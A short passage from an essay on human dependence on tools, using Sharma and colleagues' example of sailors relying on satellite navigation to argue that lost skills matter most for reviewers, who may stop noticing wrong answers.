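Finally, depending on a useful tool need not be harmful. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them, or to act on that judgement. No experiment could settle this, because it depends on what counts as harm, but it is a sensible reason not to treat every lost skill as damage that someone must repair. It applies poorly to reviewers, because a reviewer who can no longer recognise a wrong answer will not know that anything has failed, while a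 sailor will usually notice when a satellite receiver stops working.
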